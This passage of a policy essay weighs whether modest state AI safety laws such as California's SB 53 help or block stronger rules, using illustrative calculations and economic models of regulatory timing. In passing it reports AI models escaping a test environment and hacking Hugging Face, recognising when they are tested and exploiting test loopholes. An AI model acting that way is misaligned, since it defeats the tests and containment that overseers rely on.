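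Supporters of the modest laws can reply that nobody works out how to supervise auditors until there are some. That seems right, but it is a better argument for Illinois' law than for California's, which dropped the audits. A stronger law could rely on auditors if they turn out to publish findings that embarrass their clients and still get work, but not if companies can replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

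Finally, a modest law might show that the industry can survive regulation. If opponents predict that the law will stifle innovation, but companies keep releasing models and raising money after it takes effect, legislators would give the next such prediction less weight. This would work best against the objections Salib complained about, which apply to any law at all, because one law that does no damage would refute them.

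However, companies' survival under a disclosure rule is weak evidence that they would survive a release ban. A company that earns $1 million in eight minutes was unlikely to collapse under SB 53. People who have since changed their minds also had other reasons to. OpenAI opposed California's 2024 bill, but in August 2026 it called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked for stronger safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By then, one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

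Ball also changed his position, concluding in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (April 2026) that leaving AI unregulated was unlikely to work. He was persuaded by Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release generally. He did not mention any experience with California's law, and he still opposed a licensing system, preferring to have private organisations verify companies' safety claims. To separate the effect of the law from that of events like these, one could look at companies that have had no embarrassing incident of their own. If they also oppose the next bill less fiercely, and argue about its particular costs instead of repeating that regulation kills innovation, the experience of the first law has probably helped.

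### How a modest law could block a stronger one

Legislators have little time and many other problems. Once they have passed an AI safety law, they can tell voters they have acted, and the sponsor of the next bill has to explain why the first was not enough.

Some experimental evidence points to a similar effect in environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, studied how voters, environmental activists and government officials reacted to information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. They found that fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford GSB (2019) that companies may use such programmes to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, so that burdensome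 rules seem unnecessary. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reached a related result with a mathematical model, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

These studies concern voluntary measures, so they apply to weak statutes only by analogy. The effect appeared when participation was nearly universal, and a statute binds every company it covers, so the effect might be stronger for a law than for a typical voluntary programme. But passing a law concedes that the problem is the government's responsibility, and companies often adopt voluntary programmes to avoid that concession. The state AI laws also leave out smaller developers and models like DeepSeek's, so campaigners can still point to dangerous models outside the rules.

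Kodama saw no obvious reason why passing SB 53 would make an audit requirement less likely in another jurisdiction, and Illinois has since adopted one. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom, who signed SB 53, presented the 2026 panel's proposals as the next steps in strengthening California's existing framework. The proposals include a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Newsom therefore does not seem to consider the matter settled. But he presented the proposals after a series of alarming incidents, and complacency might be more of a problem in a year without such incidents.

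Researchers could test this directly by repeating the environmental experiment with a statute. They could describe SB 53 to half of a group of state legislators, then ask all of them whether officials should be able to stop a dangerous release. If the half told about SB 53 were less supportive, the worry would be well founded.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) argues that modest bills do a different kind of harm by making the danger itself less believable. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to state plainly that AI threatens human extinction and to seek rules "with teeth". He thinks that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would not respond by asking companies for annual reports, and that politicians notice the mismatch. He cites Senator Ted Cruz and Vice President JD Vance, who both treated AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary growing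 industry.

Soares understates the strength of SB 1047, which also contained a release ban, but his argument applies quite well to SB 53. A friend of his who had helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from its veto, thinking that the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have passed. Soares admits that each of them took the veto as support for the view they already held, so it did not show who was right.

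SB 53 did later become law, which is consistent with the friend's prediction. But Soares is also concerned with what politicians come to believe, so the law's passage doesn't refute him. He reports that his blunt book on extinction risk won endorsements from national security professionals and others, which surprised even the friend. The friend cautioned that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. It would be more informative to compare legislators who heard the two messages at about the same time. Soares would have a strong case if those who heard the blunt message became more willing to support a release ban than those who were asked only for disclosure.

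Companies could also use compliance as an argument against further rules. A developer that meets every requirement can tell the public and any legislator considering a new bill that it already follows the strictest AI safety law in the country. Most listeners won't know that the law didn't require the developer to show that its model was safe enough to release. OpenAI tried something similar before SB 53 passed. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

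But companies would claim to be responsible in any case, and SB 53 at least exposes them to a lawsuit if the claim is materially false. The argument also assumes that legislators would accept the claim. If a company said after a serious accident that it had followed the law, legislators might conclude that the company was innocent or that the law was too weak. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 better fits the second reaction, although the changes it requested concern monitoring and cybersecurity and would still leave release decisions to the company.

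A national ceiling is the more serious worry because it would be harder to reverse. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but says it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, and quotes Newsom's remark that it "does a little, not enough". These judgements are compatible because Congress would find the law much harder to amend than a state would. Companies facing several state laws have a reason to ask for a single national one. Congress might give them the text they already comply with and bar states from passing stricter laws.

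Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that even after the Democrats' large gains in November 2026, a strong AI bill would face a presidential veto. Overriding it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Wiblin fears that a bill with that much support might be too diluted to be useful. He also expects incident reporting and whistleblower protections to attract broad support, and those are the parts of SB 53 that Congress could most easily copy.

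Salib's article suggests the best reply. When he wrote it, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though no state had a law against catastrophic AI risk. Refusing to pass state laws therefore does not protect states from preemption, and preemption with SB 53's requirements in place is better than preemption with no requirements. The modest law does harm only if it makes Congress more willing to limit state laws, or leads members of Congress who would have held out for something stronger to settle for California's text. A federal bill's drafting history could show the second effect if sponsors began with tougher provisions and replaced them with SB 53's wording.

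In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins thought California's SB 53 could help supporters of New York's RAISE Act, who could argue that New York should at least match California. Instead, Governor Hochul replaced the bill's release ban with text from SB 53. SB 53 may have made it easier for her to weaken the bill while still signing something. But without that option she might have vetoed it, leaving New York with neither the ban nor the disclosure rules.

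The last objection is that pursuing a modest law may weaken its advocates. They have limited money, staff and goodwill with legislators, so if they spend two years on a disclosure law, they may have less left for a release ban. Some of their donors may also decide that the campaign has succeeded. The advocates' concessions can hurt them later too, since opponents will ask why a rule that was unnecessary last year is essential now.

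Winning a modest law can add to campaigners' influence as well as use it up. The LessWrong questioner suggested that even useless bills might be worth backing if they help to elect politicians who support AI legislation. Wiener has now taken his record on SB 1047 and SB 53 to Congress. Advocates can also support a modest bill while saying that it is not enough. Marcus, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, supported SB 1047 in 2024 while calling it "just a start", which would have made it easy for him to ask for more later. One could test which effect is larger by following the groups that backed the first laws. If their budgets and volunteers carried over to the next campaign, and the legislators who voted for the first bill also voted for the second, that would suggest the early campaign had created more influence than it used up.

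### How much harm to the next law is acceptable

Someone who accepts that a modest law makes a stronger one less likely might still support the modest law if it prevents enough harm by itself. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the two effects trade off.

Suppose a stronger law would halve the risk of a catastrophe if it passed in time, and has a 30% chance of doing so if the modest law is rejected. Without the modest law, the expected reduction in risk is then 0.5 × 0.30, or 15%.

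Now suppose the modest law passes and immediately removes 2% of the risk. A stronger law might still follow and halve the remaining 98%. If the chance of that is *b*, the total expected reduction is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × *b*. This equals the 15% reduction expected without the modest law when *b* is about 26.5%. The modest law is therefore worth having if it lowers the chance of a stronger law from 30% by less than about 3.5 percentage points.

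If the modest law has no direct effect, the break-even point is 30%. Any reduction in the chance of a stronger law, however slight, then makes the modest law harmful on balance, and any increase makes it worthwhile. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even point moves like this:

| Risk the modest law removes directly | Break-even chance of a stronger law |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 1% | 28.3% |
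| 2% | 26.5% |
| 5% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 15% | 0% |

At 15%, the modest law alone does as much good as waiting for the stronger law is expected to do, so it breaks even without any later law. There is little reason to think SB 53 is close to that row. If the largest companies already did most of what it requires, the top few rows are more realistic, and a small political side effect could outweigh the direct benefit.

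The political effect would also outweigh the direct effect if the modest law made a stronger one more likely. Raising the chance of a stronger law from 30% to 40% would by itself increase the expected reduction in risk from 15% to 20%. Including the modest law's 2% direct effect would bring it to 21.6%.

The stronger law's starting chance also matters. If it had only a 10% chance without the modest law, the break-even point would be about 6.1%, so the modest law could cut that chance by well over a third and still be worth having. If the starting chance were 60%, the modest law could cut it by only about a twentieth. This is roughly why Salib's argument is most persuasive to people who think nothing better is coming. Someone who thinks a release ban is within reach has more to lose by accepting the modest law.

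The calculation also assumes that the two laws reduce different parts of the risk. If the stronger law would prevent everything the modest law prevents, the break-even point in the original example rises from 26.5% to 27.1%.

Timing makes a bigger difference, because *b* is the chance that a stronger law comes soon enough to work. Suppose that without the modest law, a stronger one has a 40% chance of ever passing and a 75% chance of being in time if it does, which gives the original *b* of 30%. With the modest law, suppose the chance of ever passing rises to 60%, but legislators first spend several years studying the reports, so the chance of being in time falls to 40%. A stronger law is now more likely to pass, but *b* falls to 24%, and the total expected reduction in risk falls from 15% to about 13.8%.

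## The case for waiting, and economic models of when to regulate

Some opponents of early laws would count those years of study as a benefit. They think a legislature that acts before anyone understands the harm will probably regulate the wrong thing, burden the wrong companies and pass rules that are hard to repeal.

### Rules written before anyone understands the harm

In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argued that the RAISE Act had the wrong target. In his view, the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons lies in how easily people can get the materials, not in AI systems. He added that developers increasingly rely on tools outside the model, such as output filters and usage monitoring, and that a law about models was therefore already out of date.

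The point about materials is reasonable for a nuclear bomb, but a cyberattack needs no materials. The bill would have given companies a reason to improve their filters and monitoring, because both could be part of the technical and organisational protocols it required them to write and follow to reduce the risk.

Rinehart also asked why a company that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a standard of reasonableness before releasing a model. One answer is that a company can pass an audit by faithfully following a bad protocol. He then asked several language models how many hours a developer would need to comply with the bill. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a crushing burden. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, or about half a percent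 of the $100 million in computing costs that brought a model under the bill.

Salib's reply to Kevin Frazier dealt with the size of the fines and the vagueness of the wording. Frazier's *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025) also explained how such flaws could do lasting damage. A short-staffed attorney general might avoid suing the largest companies, which have the best lawyers, and pursue smaller ones. A $10 million fine could bankrupt a small developer, while a large one could treat it as a cost of doing business. The law would then strengthen the companies most likely to build dangerous models.

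He also worried about the courts. State judges get little training in technical subjects, and the first few would have to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk" when researchers disagree. Later judges might feel bound by their mistakes. Finally, he thought rules that apply before release often come too early for anyone to identify the critical risks. Companies would respond with longer and longer reports, which he called "accountability theatre".

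Most of these arguments apply more to a stronger law than to the modest ones that were enacted. The main fines in all three state laws now apply only to large developers, and New York has removed the phrase that Frazier expected judges to struggle with. A future release ban would bring both problems back unless its drafters found a clearer test.

It is less obvious that early rules are hard to remove. New York replaced its release ban about three months after Hochul signed it. Frazier himself mentions that Colorado has struggled over whether to go ahead with its AI law, and that California's privacy agency delayed enforcing parts of the state's privacy act. These states retreated from their rules fairly easily. Critics of a national SB 53 point out that Congress would find it harder to change course.

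Someone can accept much of the case for waiting and still support SB 53. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises the law for requiring disclosure without imposing technical standards or making companies seek approval. On this view, California is holding off on restrictions, and companies can keep experimenting while the state collects the information it needs to write rules about "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

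Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, has two doubts about the law. First, the computing threshold is fixed, while algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months. If that continued for four years, a developer could use an eighth of the computation to match a model trained at the threshold, and fall outside the law. Second, large developers must file summaries of their internal risks every quarter even if nothing has changed, which could make the useful ones harder to find. Reason Foundation warns that if the filings become routine paperwork, legislators may conclude that disclosure has failed and turn to stricter regulation, though a supporter of a release ban might welcome that.

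### The evidence dilemma

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes its account of the evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts. That assessment warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the harm.

The California Report first answers that legislators can also use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. People can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. The report then concedes to sceptics that policymakers should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools, such as a search engine.

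It also recommends measures that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), presented the bill as a response to the same dilemma.

Such measures solve the dilemma only if the evidence arrives in time to be useful. The California Report warns that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last, and that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, which the report treats as uncertain. If a law produces evidence slowly, the state might understand a danger well only when it can no longer control it.

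David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general version of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy has come to depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

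Anyone who wants to wait can cite that commission, because a law based on its findings would have dealt with dust. But because forecasts are so often wrong, Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct, rather than do nothing until they knew more. That standard applies to companies as well as legislators. California can amend a disclosure law within a year, but a company cannot withdraw a model's parameters once it has published them.

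### A two-period example

Economists have studied the same problem with formal models, but they mostly ask whether society should wait before using the technology, while Frazier and Rinehart wanted legislators to wait before making rules.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a classic analysis in 1974, using the development of natural areas as their example. If a company floods a valley to build a dam, nobody can get the valley back, but if it leaves the valley alone for a year, it can learn more about what the valley is worth and still build the dam. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra benefit, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits would miss this benefit, which is now usually called option value.

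An invented example shows how this works for AI. Suppose using a new system brings a benefit of 6 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the system is harmful, and everyone learns at the end of the first period whether it is, even if they have not used it. If it is harmful, any use causes irreversible damage of 100.

- Using the system freely brings 6 + 6, minus a 10% chance of losing 100. The expected total is 2.
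- Holding back for one period brings nothing at first. There is then a 90% chance of learning that the system is safe and gaining 6, so the expected total is 5.4.

Restraint is the better choice here because it lets people avoid the harmful system altogether. Now suppose that stopping after the first period would limit the damage to 20. Using the system freely at first is then better, with an expected value of 9.4 (6, minus an expected loss of 2, plus a 90% chance of another 6), while holding back still brings 5.4.

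The benefit of use and the chance of harm are the same in both cases. The answer differs because people can stop most of the damage in the second case and none of it in the first. With these numbers, restraint is better when one period of use would do more than 60 in damage.

If the damage is irreversible, free use is the better choice when the chance of harm is below about 6.4%. Two people who agree that a catastrophe would be permanent could therefore disagree about restraint because one of them thinks the catastrophe is much less likely.

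The same reasoning can support waiting to regulate, if the law is harder to reverse than the harm. Climate economists face a similar choice, since both emissions and expensive measures against them can be difficult to undo. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. For the AI laws, reversibility favours acting early, because a legislature can repeal a bad rule but cannot undo an attack that kills sixty people.

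### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry in their model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster, which would damage every industry still using it, and some industries cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because misuse of a better system does more harm.

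People in the model learn by watching, and each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming. A hypothetical planner who cares about everyone's welfare lets an industry adopt the new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, times the chance that the industry could not switch back, times the damage from being stuck with the new technology. As confidence grows and the new technology becomes more productive relative to the old one, the planner lets more industries switch, starting with those where the technology could do the least damage.

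Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with a 20% chance of disaster. If a disaster was coming, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the industries using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. The old technology improved by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. With these numbers, full adoption took about 40 years, and most of it came late. Their formula gives adoption by about 3% of industries after 20 years, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40.

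They also found, more surprisingly, that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. When the new technology improved by 3.8% a year, full adoption took almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster would do more damage in a disaster. Its gains in the distant future would also be so large that a few years' delay would matter little. This result holds only if the damage is large. If a disaster would cost an industry less than the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

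Private companies in the model adopt too early because they pay for only part of the damage. The government can correct this by taxing each industry according to the harm it might cause. If that is impractical, it can ban the new technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen, and allow it in the others. This would regulate the use of AI, whereas SB 53 regulates its development. It would also require regulators to know roughly which uses are dangerous, and critics like Frazier doubt that they do.

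Acemoglu and Lensman stress that all their inputs are highly uncertain, so 40 years should not be treated as a forecast. For example, they chose a 20% chance of disaster by doubling the median answer about existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may become the best policy. An effective safety law could then be a reason to use AI sooner, though opponents of regulation don't usually describe the choice that way.

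### Learning about harm through use

The planner in that model discovers the truth even if nobody uses the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed how much this assumption matters. In his two-period model, the chance of noticing a real harm equals the first-period adoption rate, so it ranges from zero if nobody adopts the technology to 100% if everyone does.

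The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period. Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more, because its expected benefits exceed its expected damage, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | If people can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **They learn only through use** | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
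| **They learn without use** | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Someone who expects the technology to do more harm than good would normally never use it, and so would never find out if that belief was wrong. A limited trial may be worth its expected loss because it could show that wider use is safe.

The same change of assumption reverses the result of the irreversible case in the earlier example. If people learn nothing by holding back, they still believe at the start of the second period that the chance of harm is 10%. One period of use would bring a benefit of 6 and an expected loss of 10, so they hold back again and gain nothing. Free use still brings 2, so restraint is now the worse choice.

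A trial at a tenth of full scale might be better than either. It would bring a benefit of 0.6 and an expected loss of 1. If it revealed whether the harm was real, there would then be a 90% chance of gaining 6 from full use, for an expected total of 5. But under Gans's rule, a trial of that size would detect a real harm only one time in ten. A trial that found no harm would lower the chance of harm from 10% to about 9.1%, still too high to justify full use. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, but that advice depends on finding experiments that reveal much more than their size suggests.

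His argument works best for the harms he had in mind, such as misinformation and damage to education, which depend on how large numbers of people react to AI. It is much less convincing for biological weapons. A company can test whether a model gives expert-level help before releasing it, and nobody would release such a model to find out what harm it causes. However, the California Report cites evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so the tests may understate the danger.

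*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It models a company that takes more risks than society would like and may know more than its regulator. The best policy in the model is a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information comes in. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later, and of the policies considered, this one gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows.

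Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how tight the cap should be today. The 2023 public letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments seemed premature to them in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Waiting can also give researchers time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In the main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if every available computer were used for safety work, and the deadline would allow 30 months.

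If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises. Nobody has measured how productive it is, and the scenario rests on the judgements of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. A year's delay might therefore improve safety a great deal or very little.

### What the models leave open about disclosure laws

All of these models are about holding a technology back, and SB 53 barely does that. So neither Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for slow adoption nor Gans's argument for speed shows whether SB 53 is a good law.

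The law would mainly help people learn faster, and the two-period example gives a rough idea of what that could be worth. Suppose again that stopping after the first period would limit the damage to 20, but now nobody notices the harm unless the company's reports reveal it. Without reports, people use the system in both periods and suffer the full damage, for an expected total of 2. With reports that always reveal the harm, they stop after the first period and the expected total rises to 9.4. Reports that revealed the harm half the time would be worth half the difference, or 3.7.

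The reports are useless if all the damage happens at once or if nobody acts on them. Under SB 53, acting on them would require the company to stop voluntarily or the legislature to pass another law in time.

Information is most valuable before anyone uses the system. If tests showed at the start whether the system was safe, people would use a safe system in both periods and never use a harmful one, for an expected total of 10.8. SB 53 lets a company publish its risk assessment on the day of release, when it is too late for much of that gain. A law that made companies send their test results to the state a few months before release would still be a disclosure law, but it could be considerably more useful.

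Misleading company reports could also do harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people adopt the technology faster as they become more confident that it is safe, so such reports would speed up the use of a dangerous system.

The models also leave out most of the politics. They assume a planner or regulator who acts on new information as soon as it arrives, so they don't estimate how often legislators would decide that the first law had already dealt with the problem.

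## How delay can make later restrictions ineffective

A legislature that acts three years after it learns of a danger may be regulating a different technology. Some restrictions would still work by then, though they would be more burdensome, and others would fail completely. Whether the early laws are causing a harmful delay depends on what each stronger restriction needs in order to work.

### The stronger measures and their proponents

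Anthropic supported all three state laws, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent testers to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, an arrangement he modelled on aviation regulation. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft.

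He said he hadn't asked for this sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen this problem in its own voluntary safety policy, where he thought a rigid list of requirements could easily put 95% of the effort into ones that hardly mattered. But he worried that policymakers' early actions were now "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

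In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown at the time.

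In September, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned these proposals into principles for legislation. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Another would let the authorities halt the training or use of extremely capable models that miss safety standards, according to a Turkish news report, NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

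He still regards a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has drafted a treaty for such a halt, which might last decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOPs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Governments would locate the world's AI chips and inspect how their owners use them, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

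Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Each of these measures needs something that delay could take away:

| Measure | Proposed by | What it needs | How delay could remove it |
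|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Amodei | The harm would come after release, and tests can reveal it | Companies do more with unreleased models; models recognise tests |
| Security rules for weights | Amodei | Nobody has stolen or published the weights | Every theft or publication is permanent |
| Cap on training compute | Scher and colleagues | Dangerous models need more computing power than most people can get | Algorithms improve and chips spread |
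| Waiting period for new models | Amodei | Research slows when the newest model can't take part | Older models become able to do the research themselves |
| Tools for a coordinated slowdown | "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | Governments build them before they need them | The emergency comes first |
| Verified international halt | Scher and colleagues | The US and China agree, and inspectors can find the chips | More countries acquire chips and the skill to use them |

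### Published weights

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model first gives expert-level help with a biological weapon on 1 March. If the same lag applies to that skill, anyone can download a comparable model by early July. California's SB 53 took three months to go into effect after Newsom signed it, and drafting and passing a law takes additional time, so a ban that a legislature started writing in March would almost certainly take effect after the first such release.

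The lag for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer than the average, because a developer can leave pathogen research out of the training data or decide not to publish a model that does badly on safety tests. But the three state laws require neither precaution, so the lag depends on the least careful company that can reach the frontier.

A late ban could still stop the next and presumably more capable model, but it would leave existing models in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its model R1, four times the limit in their draft treaty. The treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale, but R1 is an open-weight model and people already have copies. Scher and colleagues accept this and aim to preserve access to current AI systems. If governments signed the treaty after a company had published a model that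 could design a pandemic virus, that model would be one of the current systems.

Theft of model weights is also permanent, so a rule on securing them protects only those that haven't yet been stolen. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that such a rule would have been useful a year earlier.

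### A fixed threshold and better algorithms

When the Reason Foundation doubted California's fixed threshold, it assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months, or improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Other estimates are higher, with yearly factors of 3, 6 or even 16.

If training a capability takes 10^26 operations today, in three years it would take 10^26 divided by the cube of the yearly efficiency gain. With a threefold gain each year, that is 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24 operations. The last column below shows how long the training would then take on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The calculation is based on each chip doing 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed at low precision.

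| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 2 × 10^25 | 42 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^24 | 7 years |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^23 | 11 months |
| 16 times | 2 × 10^22 | 18 days |

A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would not cover the model in any row, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover it only in the first. The draft treaty would ban the training run in the first two rows and require approval for it in the other two. But in the last row, the developer could ignore the treaty and finish in under three weeks with equipment that inspectors aren't looking for.

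A sixteenfold gain is unlikely to continue for three years, but the table shows that a computing cap could still be a strong control in 2029 or be close to worthless, depending on which rate is assumed. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. A cap based on training operations would miss that extra power.

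A reasonable reply is that legislators chose the threshold to catch the most capable models, which will probably keep using more than 10^26 operations. The law would miss only models that catch up later using less computation. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks if defenders have used the leading models to repair their software in the meantime. It is much less tolerable for biological weapons, where Amodei thinks the attacker has a strong advantage. A city that couldn't stop an engineered virus in 2026 may be no better prepared in 2029, when many more people could get help making one.

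Legislators can also lower the computing limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that sets a legally binding limit in each member country and reduces it as algorithms improve. This works as long as the agency can inspect everyone above the new limit. Five to eight companies are easy to supervise, but if the limit had to fall to 10^22, the agency would be supervising universities and small businesses, and would need far more inspectors and far more intrusive powers.

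Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions would slow the decline in the table once the treaty took effect, but inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than chips. The restrictions also wouldn't reverse efficiency gains that researchers had already published.

Three years is also how long a proposed federal law, the Frontier AI Act, would prevent states from passing certain rules of their own. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, who objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the Reason Foundation's rate, he is exaggerating. If training costs fell sixfold each year, the capability that had justified a state's threshold would cost less than a hundredth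 as much to train by the time the state returned to the subject.

### Models that companies use before release

A release ban addresses only dangers that start when customers get the model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found during an 11-week investigation in 2026 that Anthropic had trained three models between July and October that it had not released, and that its staff were using unreleased models to build better ones. If one of these models had escaped Anthropic's control or helped an employee attack someone, a law about releases would have been irrelevant.

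New York's amended act has this gap, which the original bill avoided. Drafters can close it with a few words, and Amodei's November principles would extend risk assessments to training and internal use. When companies released each model soon after they finished it, a release ban covered most of the period in which the model could do harm. Delay makes the same ban less effective because it covers less of that period as companies keep more capable models to themselves for longer.

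A government also has to know which models to block, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that approving models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do later. They say companies could end up carrying on dangerously "with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams).

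That argument is partly about current models, and would apply even to an approval law that Congress passed tomorrow. Delay makes the problem worse only if models get better at hiding their abilities faster than testers get better at finding them, and testers could improve faster. The case for acting early is that an agency can practise on older, less capable models while its mistakes are still survivable.

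### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, each month of legislative delay allows more AI progress than the last. METR's investigation is the best public evidence on whether this has begun. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

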